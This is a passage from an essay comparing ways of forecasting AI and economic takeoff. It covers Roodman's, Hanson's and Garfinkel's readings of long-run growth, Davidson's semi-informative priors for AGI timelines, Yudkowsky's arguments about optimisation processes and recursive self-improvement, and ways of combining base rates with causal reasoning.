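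The smooth curve mostly fits the record well, but it fits the industrial revolution poorly. Roodman fitted the model to the data before each date and compared its simulations with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths, which suggests that the nineteenth century broke with earlier growth, as Hanson's steps imply. Since 1990 growth has been slower than the model predicts. Output took 19 years to double after 2000, so Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years has not appeared either.

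The shape matters because a smooth curve has no typical jump to extrapolate. On Roodman's graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small fluctuations in a long rise, so the next speed-up need not be 57 times or any other particular multiple. Roodman and Hanson still agree that the long record points to far faster growth, probably through AI.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts the historical record. He looked at several sets of ancient data, including archaeological ones that he believes economists had not used. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. Some widely used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted an equation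 like Roodman's to population data up to 1700, the estimate of B lay roughly between -0.2 and 0.5, so the data could not rule out steady growth.

If the modern speed-up was a one-off, Hanson's reference class has only one well-documented member and Roodman's trend is very short. So Garfinkel sees less reason than either of them to expect another explosion.

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that many of the old figures are unreliable, but pointed out that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against smooth acceleration. He added that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better simply because it has more numbers to adjust. The data after 1500, which are the most trustworthy, fit continuous acceleration much better than they fit three steady rates. Garfinkel answered that farming and industrial societies differed in so many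 ways, from their sources of energy to their attitudes to commerce, that a real break would not be surprising. He thought the two accounts were at least comparably plausible.

Hanson was never very confident that his series would continue. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky objected that the causes behind the earlier growth would change with AI, and asked how surprised Hanson would be if the pattern broke. Hanson replied in a comment that he put the probability of the series "not continuing roughly as it has" at about 1/4 to 1/2. He would feel only "one or two bits of surprise", as much as one should feel on seeing a coin land heads once or twice in a row. He therefore considered his forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks about as likely as not, or somewhat likelier.

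### Davidson's failed trials

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) forecasts AGI using, as its main evidence, the fact that nobody had built it yet. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since received only a short annual report on the number of researchers, the amount of computation they use, and whether AGI exists. He asks what this person should believe in 2021.

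He starts with a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for a similar puzzle. Suppose you know nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed at the outset that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of all days that had a sunrise.

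With AGI, every real trial has failed. After n failed years the only success on the books is the imaginary one, so the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2). Counting 64 failed years from 1956, that is 1/66. The chance of failing for another 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI within 16 years.

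The trouble appears when n is zero. The rule then gives 1/2, an even chance that the researchers of 1956 would build AGI in their first year. Davidson lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point, which he calls the first-trial probability, f. Instead of two imaginary observations there are 1/f of them, still with one success. After n real failures the chance on the next trial is

1/(1/f + n)

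With f = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule. With f = 1/300 the forecaster imagines 300 earlier years containing one success, and after 64 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/379, or about 96%, so the chance of AGI within those 16 years is about 4%.

Both answers use the same 64 failures, so the fivefold difference between them comes entirely from f. Someone using Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given such a long run of failures only a 1 in 65 chance, and should have been very surprised by it. Someone who started at 1/300 would have given it an 82% chance, so the failures lower that person's yearly estimate only from 1/300 to 1/364.

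In this framework, decades of unfulfilled hopes are only weak evidence that AGI is far away, though sceptics sometimes treat them as strong evidence. Davidson points out that a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone tried to build AGI, that doing so would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

He uses reference classes to choose f. One is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Another is developments that transform work and society. After considering how often such things succeed, he favours a value of f between 1/1000 and 1/100, and finds anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 hard to justify. Under his rule, f = 1/300 means even odds of success within the first 300 years, or by about 2256.

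### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are an odd way to count attempts to build AI, because a handful of academics did AI research in the 1950s and by 2021 it was a large industry. Davidson therefore also counted trials by the total number of years that researchers had worked on AI, and by the computation that went into the largest systems. In both cases a trial is a fixed percentage increase, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 counts for as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He expected both quantities to keep growing fast over the following decade, so these methods count many more trials before 2036 than calendar years do, which raises the probability of success.

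| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All the figures are probabilities of AGI by 2036. The last column assumes that serious work on AGI began only in 2000, which leaves fewer failures to count.

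To reach a single answer, Davidson took a weighted average. His central version gives 30% each to years, researchers and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He adjusted these weights according to how well each version had predicted the failure to build AGI up to 2020. This gives AGI a probability of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% for 2036. He says that he set the weights by intuition and that other people using the framework would get different results.

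One might object that nobody builds a complicated technology by repeating the same gamble every year. A LessWrong commenter on Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, denied that a "first trial" is clearly defined or has a sensible probability, and called the whole approach useless. Davidson had partly anticipated this. He argues that the trials are a convenience, and that one can instead work directly with a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require. His results depend more on the inputs than on the form of that distribution. This answers the complaint about repeated gambles, but f remains a matter of judgement.

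The framework also excludes evidence of progress by design. In the calendar version, the chance for the coming year falls each year that AGI doesn't arrive, from 1/364 to 1/365 and so on, even if researchers have just solved most of the remaining problems. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people who would then look at such evidence, much as Kahneman treats a base rate. If 8% were used as a final forecast, it would leave out nearly everything anyone has learned about how AI works.

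Hanson, one of the reviewers of the full report, uses a reference class that implies a transition to a new growth mode would be substantially overdue by about 2100. Davidson's central estimate leaves an 80% chance that AGI will still not exist then. The two events are not the same, but Hanson thinks AI is the most likely cause of a new mode, so the forecasts are hard to reconcile. They differ because the two men chose different reference classes, not because either made an obvious mistake in his arithmetic. In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and mentions a critic who put the idea of an intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, with an alleged success rate of zero.

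There are no track records yet to help decide between such forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe the whole field as immature, partly because it has no resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration. Their chapter on methods covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models that project computing power, and the extrapolation of trends. It has no heading for priors like Davidson's, but the criticism applies to his forecast too. His date of 2036 is ten years away, and one outcome will be little evidence of whether 8% was a reasonable figure. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for a range of plausible scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities, which is probably the best use for a method whose answers range from 1% to 18%.

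## The case for reasoning from optimisation processes

Hanson and Davidson each had to choose which past cases to count, and different choices changed their answers by large factors. Yudkowsky thought that no choice of cases would work for AI, because AI would change the causes behind all the past cases. He proposed reasoning about those causes directly. He made this argument in blog posts from June and November 2008, which appear in his debate volume with Hanson, and at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

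### Three kinds of problem

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems by how well people understand the causes and whether those causes will stay the same.

When the parts of a system behave in precisely predictable ways, someone who knows every part thoroughly can work out exactly what the system will do, even if nothing like it has ever existed. Yudkowsky called this the strong inside view. Engineers can use it to calculate the path of the first moon rocket or to verify a computer chip before anyone has made one.

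Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for ordinary projects such as a school curriculum. He thought AI suited neither that approach nor detailed modelling, because the forces at work will differ from those behind earlier events and nobody knows in detail how AI's parts will behave. That left the weak inside view, which is loose reasoning about causes that gives no numbers. He was willing to say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should halve.

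He admitted that he had adopted this attitude before he found the argument for it. When he was younger, he had used trends in computing to predict when machines would match the brain, but he stopped after deciding that the required hardware depended on the design of the software. At a meeting in Oxford, Hanson surprised him by suggesting that they check his theory against past growth rates, because it had never occurred to him that the theory ought to produce numbers.

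On this account, how safely a trend can be extrapolated depends on what will change in the meantime. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every 18 months. In 2008 Yudkowsky wouldn't have bet against someone who extended it to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of machines that could do the engineers' work.

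The weak inside view lacks the kind of track record that supports the outside view for ordinary projects. Yudkowsky himself could not think of a historical case in which causal reasoning had conflicted with an extrapolated trend and won. He relied instead on the beginning of life and the beginning of human thought, two changes he thought were too large for any earlier trend to have predicted.

### The first replicator

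Before there was life, the chance of finding a particular kind of object depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it lasted. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass their qualities on to new stars. In *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky measures the improbability of a pattern in bits, where each bit halves the chance of getting it by luck. A pattern of 40 bits turns up about once in a trillion random samples. He would not expect to find 1,000 bits of working design anywhere in a universe where patterns arose only by luck.

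The first molecule that copied itself changed this. In his example, such a molecule has a 10^-30 chance of forming in a given place and then makes 10^10 copies of itself. An observer sampling places at random would now find it with a probability of about 10^-20, ten billion times higher than before. But copying alone would only have filled a tidal pool with one kind of molecule.

The errors mattered more, because they started natural selection. New designs were now small variations on ones that had already worked, whereas each new star had been a fresh random draw from much the same distribution.

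Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between searching and growing with a thought experiment in which someone removes several tons of primitive replicators from the early Earth and puts in a few dozen modern cells. The total mass of life would fall, but life would have advanced by billions of years of evolution, and its mass would recover after a handful of doublings. Hanson's growth modes are based on population and output, both of which would drop in this example at the moment of the greatest advance.

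Someone who had watched only stars and planets would have thought a squirrel absurd. Yudkowsky's story is good evidence that trends can fail completely. It is much weaker evidence for the weak inside view, because he doubted that the method would have led him to foresee squirrels, even after seeing the first replicator. Hanson accepted the history, except that he thought life had probably started before the Earth formed.

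### Object level and meta level

Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, the things an optimisation process improves, from the meta level, the process that improves them. In biology, cats and butterflies are on the object level and natural selection is on the meta level. A cat's body is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it.

One adaptation often makes others possible, so the object level, the organisms themselves, can change faster and faster. The meta level, natural selection, hardly changes, because an adaptation such as better eyesight in a cat does not improve it. Sex was a rare exception. It changed how evolution works by letting it combine useful mutations that had arisen in different ancestors. Yudkowsky counts cells and DNA among the other rare exceptions.

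He considered human thought the only other break comparable to the first replicator. Animals had brains long before, but beavers build dams and cannot design hives, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. People can design almost anything, and speech and writing let each generation build on the designs of the last.

Natural selection is much slower than a human designer because even helpful mutations spread slowly, and most die out by chance. In a population of N individuals, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread to everyone. For a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, that is about 768 generations. Such a mutation has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all.

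Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines two observers who have seen evolution but never an intelligent creature. The first predicts that brains with language will eventually need only centuries to design complex machines. The second objects that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this, and that hand axes are crude compared with a dividing cell. Even the first observer is far too cautious, guessing that a billion years from now brains might design a thousand-part machine in as little as a decade. One reader called the dialogue a brilliant parable for the possibility of radical change, but saw nothing in it about the probability.

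Writing and the scientific method have improved how people think, but people have not redesigned the brain. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, could not rewrite his mind to follow it. Yudkowsky therefore sees nearly all of history as consisting of processes that improve other things while staying much the same themselves.

### What makes a search fast

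In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky attributes the speed of an optimisation process to three factors. The first is how many better designs lie within easy reach of the current one, and how much better they are. The second is the resources used in the search, such as the number of organisms or the amount of computing power. The third is the efficiency of the search, meaning how much searching those resources allow.

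More resources do not always bring a proportional gain. In a small population, some useful mutations may not occur in every generation, and they will occur sooner in a larger one. Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution would rise with the logarithm of population size. If so, going from 1,000 organisms to 100,000 would make evolution about 1.7 times as fast, not 100 times. He stressed that he had not done the mathematics.

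He then went through some major events in the history of life and explained what each had changed.

| Event | What changed, in Yudkowsky's account |
|---|---|
| Cells | Richer options, because chemicals inside a shared boundary benefit from one another's work |
| DNA | Richer options, because the molecule that stores the design no longer has to do the work as well; also more accurate copying |
| Sex | A more efficient search |
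| Multicellular animals | Richer options, because cells with the same genes can specialise |
| Farming | More resources, in the form of many more human brains |

The categories are loose. Yudkowsky called it a matter of taste whether cells count as a change to the meta level, and when he reached DNA he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

One development can also lead to others. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) suggests that farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and the records led to writing. Food surpluses and cities also allowed some people to specialise. The essay says that one person who spent a lifetime on a subject would add more than a hundred farmers who thought about it occasionally. Progress can therefore accelerate for a long time through object-level discoveries, even if nobody improves the process of discovery.

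### Folding the graph in on itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI would use its abilities to improve the process that produced them. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people could, including its own successors.

Yudkowsky pictures a graph with the optimisation power going into a process on one axis and the quality of the resulting designs on the other. Natural selection supplied roughly constant power, so the shape of the graph determined how fast its designs improved. If an AI redesigns itself, the quality of the design determines how much optimisation power goes into the process, which Yudkowsky calls folding the graph in on itself. He compares this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow, who covers distance linearly at a constant speed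 but exponentially if his speed is proportional to the distance already covered.

The feedback has to repeat for growth to compound. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, describes someone with an income of $100,000 a year who acquires bonds that pay another $500. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings still grow in a straight line, only slightly steeper than before. They grow exponentially only if the owner keeps using the interest to buy more bonds. Similarly, an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, benefits only once from being applied to itself. The new compiler runs faster but makes the same improvements as the old one, so a second application gains nothing.

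A toy model shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. It is only an illustration and does not come from Yudkowsky. Let y be the ability of an AI, starting at 1, and suppose that

growth in y per year = 0.1 × y^k

The exponent k measures how strongly present ability affects further improvement. When k is zero, present ability has no effect, as when outside engineers of constant ability do all the work.

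| Year | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

At k = 1, growth is exponential, with a steady doubling time. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, as Roodman's curve for the world economy did. His estimate of 0.55 for B corresponds to a k of 1.55, but it describes economies run by human brains. A real AI would run into physical limits before its growth became infinite.

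A value of k above 1 doesn't guarantee a sudden takeoff. With k = 1.1 the formula takes 100 years to reach infinity, and with k = 2 it takes ten. Multiplying the constant 0.1 by 100 makes everything happen 100 times sooner. A forecast that AI will go from human ability to superintelligence in days needs support for the values of both k and the constant.

Two opposing effects determine k. A more able designer gets more done in a year, which raises k, but later improvements may be harder to find, which lowers it. If the work done per year is proportional to y and the difficulty rises with the square root of y, then growth is 0.1 × y / y^0.5 = 0.1 × y^0.5, so k is 0.5. If each improvement makes the next ones easier, k will be above 1.

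Yudkowsky argued that the evolution of human ancestors shows no sign that each equal gain in intelligence takes exponentially more work than the last, as critics often suggest it might. By the figures in his 2013 report, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. If each advance had required ten times as much natural selection as the one before, the later interval should have been much longer.

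The evidence is rough, since nobody has a scale for comparing the two advances. Competition among human ancestors also probably came to depend more on brains, so stronger selection for intelligence may have hidden a rise in difficulty. And what is hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or the reverse. Yudkowsky argued that engineers should find the whole route easier, because they can hold an unfinished design in mind. Evolution, by contrast, has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because a half-formed wheel is useless to an animal.

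Even a perfect record of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve would supply only half the information needed to estimate k. The other half is how much faster a designer works as it improves itself. The evolution of intelligence provides no data on this, because genes for better brains never made natural selection more efficient.

### What the reactor comparison adds

Yudkowsky compares runaway feedback to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key quantity was the multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions each fission caused. While the factor was below 1, the radiation rose and then levelled off each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further. At 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down.

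The radiation doubled that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the factor had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky argues that the speed of AI improvement would likewise depend on how long each round takes. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly even if each improvement led on average to more than one other. An AI that could rewrite its own software, or rent more computers, might get through many rounds in the same time.

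He sketches three outcomes. If returns are poor, self-improvement slows to a stop. If each round of investment yields slightly more than went into it, AI speeds up the economy gradually, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If returns are much higher and arrive quickly, one system may leave everyone else behind.

A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that the reactor story did not answer Hanson, who had no reason to deny that cycles can cause abrupt changes. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky had no such calculation for AI, and he acknowledged in 2013 that nobody understood intelligence well enough to make one. The comparison shows why a small difference in returns could matter enormously, but not whether AI's returns will be above or below the self-sustaining threshold.

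### Moore's law and faster engineers

Yudkowsky supports his distrust of trends with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas examined the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Economists had observed the pattern while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank tolerated more inflation in the hope of lowering unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the pattern shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should predict the effects of a new policy from things the policy would not change, such as people's preferences and available technology.

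Yudkowsky had met a similar problem when he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law to computers with a billion times the power of a human brain. He wanted to know why the pace would stay the same once such machines existed. Kurzweil replied that the machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as the cause and the intelligence as the effect. In his view, chips improved every 18 months because human engineers needed about that long to improve them.

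He then applied Moore's law to the engineers themselves. Suppose engineers working at a constant speed take 18 months to double the speed of computers. If the engineers are instead programs running on those computers, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and the infinite series of doublings takes 36 months in total.

Yudkowsky did not believe the figure of 36 months. It is too short because, as he observed, chip-makers spent exponentially more on research over the decades in which Moore's law held, so a fixed group of engineers would have needed longer for each doubling than for the last. If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 18 months, 12.6 months, 8.8 months and so on, for a total of 60 months. If each takes twice as much, the engineers' extra speed only just compensates, and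 every doubling takes 18 months.

Kurzweil had suggested something like that last case, in which problems get harder exactly as fast as engineers improve. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two rates to match. He also noted that computing power had doubled faster than the cost of the research behind it, which suggests that the difficulty rises by less than a factor of two with each doubling.

In his more extreme example, engineers think a million times faster than people. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would get through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. He asked whether anyone still believed that these engineers would need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

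The engineers might still need much of that time if most of it went on building factories and running experiments, which fast thinking does not speed up directly. Yudkowsky expected an AI to avoid this problem by improving its software first. Still, the example is a strong reason to think the old pace would not simply continue. The Lucas critique alone is a reason to distrust the old curve, whether progress speeds up or slows down. Predicting faster progress also requires the premise that much of the time went on the engineers' thinking.

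### Whether the argument can do without analogy

Yudkowsky often presents causal reasoning as an alternative to analogy. On the extropy-chat list in 2005, he told Hanson that an outside view requires data that are close to independent draws from the same source, like repeated rolls of one die. He said that comparisons with a few past events do not qualify.

His own argument nevertheless moves from evolution and human brains to AI. After describing the folded graph, he conceded that "all of this is still mere analogic reasoning", and the sentence remains in the later book version, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on the site Read the Sequences. He thought such analogies were good at best for qualitative predictions, and said he chose among them using other beliefs that he had not yet explained. A comment under *Surprised by Brains*, apparently his own, repeats this and adds that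 the dialogue was mainly meant to stop readers from dismissing a large change as absurd.

In a reply to Hanson, he illustrated causal reasoning with an example. A person can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. A chemist who has never heard of a case of hemlock poisoning can make the same prediction from the fact that the poison blocks signals from nerves to muscles. The chemist's prediction still depends on long experience of how molecules behave.

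Forecasters of AI in 2008 had no comparable knowledge of its parts. They did not know how much ability an AI would gain from more computing power, or how hard it would be to find better algorithms. They had to use evolution and brains in place of the missing measurements, and how well that works depends on whether AI resembles them in the ways that matter. Hanson makes the same kind of judgement when he puts farming and AI in one class, and he thought both men were choosing which features of the past to keep and which to ignore.

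The argument therefore relies on analogy more for some claims than for others. We can infer from fairly ordinary knowledge about research that faster researchers would make faster progress. Yudkowsky's sense of the scale of the change relies much more on comparison. He wrote that he would compare the arrival of self-improving AI only with the dawn of life. He meant this as a guide to the event's size, not as a trend to extrapolate, but a single comparison is very little evidence for judging size.

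### Hanson's test against history

In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, posted the same day in June 2008 as Yudkowsky's account of the two levels, Hanson worked out what the theory predicted about past events. The largest speed-ups should have come from new optimisation processes, meaning natural selection and human culture. Improvements to those processes, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should have brought much smaller speed-ups, and object-level inventions smaller ones still.

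Hanson compared this with the most dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria at 3.5 billion, complex single cells at 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction at 1.1 billion and multicellular animals at 0.6 billion. By his count, perhaps two of the five were changes to the meta level, and none was a new optimisation process. The arrival of human culture was far less noticeable in the fossil record. He acknowledged that the record was too poor for a strong test.

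Hanson had better data on the recent past. The rise of humans, farming and industry had each sped up growth by broadly similar factors, whereas the theory seemed to imply that the rise of humans should have sped it up far more than the other two. He also doubted that meta-level inventions had caused the later changes. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for agriculture. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

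He concluded from this that an AI system might be able to change every part of itself and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes. The invention that first let a machine change every part of itself might therefore not be very dramatic.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Hanson was reading too much into the post, and that he himself had not thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect the next change to the meta level to cause a speed-up if such changes had not caused past speed-ups.

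Yudkowsky replied more fully in November, in *Observing Optimization*, arguing that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a new breed of wolf uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting. It will replace the old breed, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the same prey will feed about 9% fewer wolves. Evolution has produced a better hunter, but the population has fallen. Better weapons can likewise reduce the number of people.

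Complexity is not a reliable measure of progress either. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the biologist George Williams: the "lowly" liver fluke has a far more elaborate life cycle than a frog, taking a series of different forms in water, snails and sheep. Yudkowsky would have preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. He expected sex to have sped this up, but he could not say how the change would appear in fossils, or even whether sex should have led to more species or fewer.

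In *Life's Story Continues*, posted the same day, he rejected the idea that an invention's effect depends only on its level. Some object-level inventions have enormous effects because they make so many others possible. Changes to the meta level are rare because natural selection cannot plan ahead. A mutation that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later will disappear unless it also helps its carriers within a generation or two. Most of the speed-ups in the record should therefore come from the object level. An AI or its designers could improve the meta level on purpose, which gave him an answer to Hanson's question about AI.

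Hanson agreed in a comment that an innovation's effect depends on much more than its level, and that innovations at the meta level may well be larger on average. He was more critical of *Observing Optimization*, writing that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, "I sure hope you have some data you can ...". Yudkowsky answered that this depended on how heavily he relied on the theory. To predict a doubling time he would need a close fit to past data, but he was asking only whether growth would fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. Hanson has kept to his objection, and in *Vet Abstractions* he calls the use of untested concepts his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

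Yudkowsky was right that population is a poor measure of how fast evolution improves its designs. But his reply made the theory very hard to refute from history, because anyone who can attribute each speed-up afterwards to richer options, more resources or a better search can explain almost any sequence of events. Hanson's test had a similar weakness, because he had to decide for himself which level each event belonged to.

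In 2013 Yudkowsky partly met the demand for evidence. He proposed that each side write down the growth curves it considered possible and state which of them past observations ruled out. The next step would be to put the rival accounts into a common form and eventually calculate the probability of each outcome. He believed history already ruled out most regular curves that would not end in an explosion, but his report presented this work as an open problem and did not include the calculations.

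Yudkowsky made one prediction that later events could contradict. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, anyone who turns a capable process on itself "should either see it flatline, or FOOM", and is extremely unlikely to see progress at anything like a human pace. Feedback alone does not guarantee either outcome, because in the toy model with k = 0.5 ability keeps growing without ever stalling or exploding. Yudkowsky allowed that some systems near the boundary between flatlining and exploding would improve slowly and steadily, but he thought the boundary need not be wide and expected any such system to move towards the explosion. He would be wrong if AI systems took on a growing share of AI research for many years while progress stayed slow enough for people to follow.

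## The case for combining the two methods

A forecaster can both count past cases and reason about causes, as Hanson did in his forecast of the next growth mode. Many forecasters think nobody should rely on either method alone, because the two go wrong in different ways. A reference class misleads when the causes behind it change, whereas a causal argument can leave out a cause or contain a mistake.

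### Starting from a base rate and adjusting

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to start from a base rate and adjust it for the particulars of the case, as Kahneman recommended for the curriculum project. Tetlock gives the same advice, and Kokotajlo summarises the procedure that Tetlock saw his best forecasters use. They break a question into smaller ones, look for a base rate for each, adjust it cautiously and seek out other people's views. They repeat this until further work is no longer worthwhile, and they base the final number on several models, reference classes and experts.

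In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, those who explained everything by a single big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many small ones. But he thinks the single-idea experts build detailed causal models that more eclectic forecasters can then evaluate and combine. On this view, Yudkowsky's theory could improve a forecast about AI even if nobody should adopt it whole.

One reason to begin with the base rate is that people tend to assign too much probability to detailed stories. Kokotajlo discovered this while estimating the chances of human extinction from various causes. Each number seemed reasonable, but he realised they would add up to more than 100%, so he had to lower them all. A forecaster who first sets a total and then divides it among the causes can't make this mistake.

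Developers now give AI systems similar advice. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on 230 events from a prediction market. They told each model to start with the outside view, then move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justified. Without access to news, the models' Brier scores averaged about 0.77, roughly what they would have scored by giving every outcome equal probability. All 12 did better when they could search the news. The best reached 0.546, still behind the market's 0.498, although traders may have known things that the news archive left out. Details of each case clearly helped, but the experiment can't show whether the advice about base rates did too, because every model received it.

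The instructions include a formula that shows why the procedure is harder for an unprecedented event. If something has happened k times in n years, the probability that it will happen in the next t years is

1 − e^(−kt/n)

An event that happened three times in 30 years therefore has an 18% chance of happening in the next two years. If an event has never happened, k is zero and the formula gives zero, however long the period. The forecaster then has to borrow a rate from other kinds of event, as Davidson did for AGI, and the size of the adjustment depends on how well the borrowed rate fits.

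### Several reference classes at once

Yudkowsky complained that people play "reference class tennis", with each side insisting on its own class, and that forecasts based on a single class are more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, suggested a remedy in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), which proposed using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with whatever the forecaster knows about causes.

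His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. You can predict how much you will enjoy a meal from online reviews, a friend's opinion and your own liking for Asian food, giving more weight to the sources that have been accurate before. Suppose they all point to a Thai restaurant, but on the way there you eat a fruit containing a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. You should now expect not to enjoy the meal much, despite the reviews, because you know how the molecule works and the reviewers had presumably not eaten the fruit. Yudkowsky makes the same kind of argument about AI, but without measurements like those scientists have made of the fruit's effect.

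Muehlhauser also gave an example of causal reasoning beating a trend, which Yudkowsky had been unable to do. The speed at which processors carry out instructions one after another had risen for decades, through several changes of technology, so anyone simply extrapolating would have expected the rise to continue. Someone who understood the physics could have expected heat and power use to stop the rise around 2005, and it stopped in 2004.

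A reader of Muehlhauser's article suspected hindsight. Muehlhauser already had a researcher looking into the chip industry's predictions for another project, and the findings, posted under the article, were mixed. Engineers had known since at least 1974 that current would leak through transistors as they shrank, and their estimates of when this would become critical were quite accurate. The industry warned in its reports that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would. Until 2007 the industry kept listing processor speeds in these reports that proved far too high, although it described them as targets. The engineers knew what would go wrong and roughly when, but not whether someone would find a way round it. The industry's history of overcoming obstacles was relevant to that question, but it would have wrongly suggested that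 someone would.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A causal argument can be mistaken even when it looks watertight, and this limits how extreme a forecast based on it should be. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequences for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

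P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk from a flawed argument alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. A statistical study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

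Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States would create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. But the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

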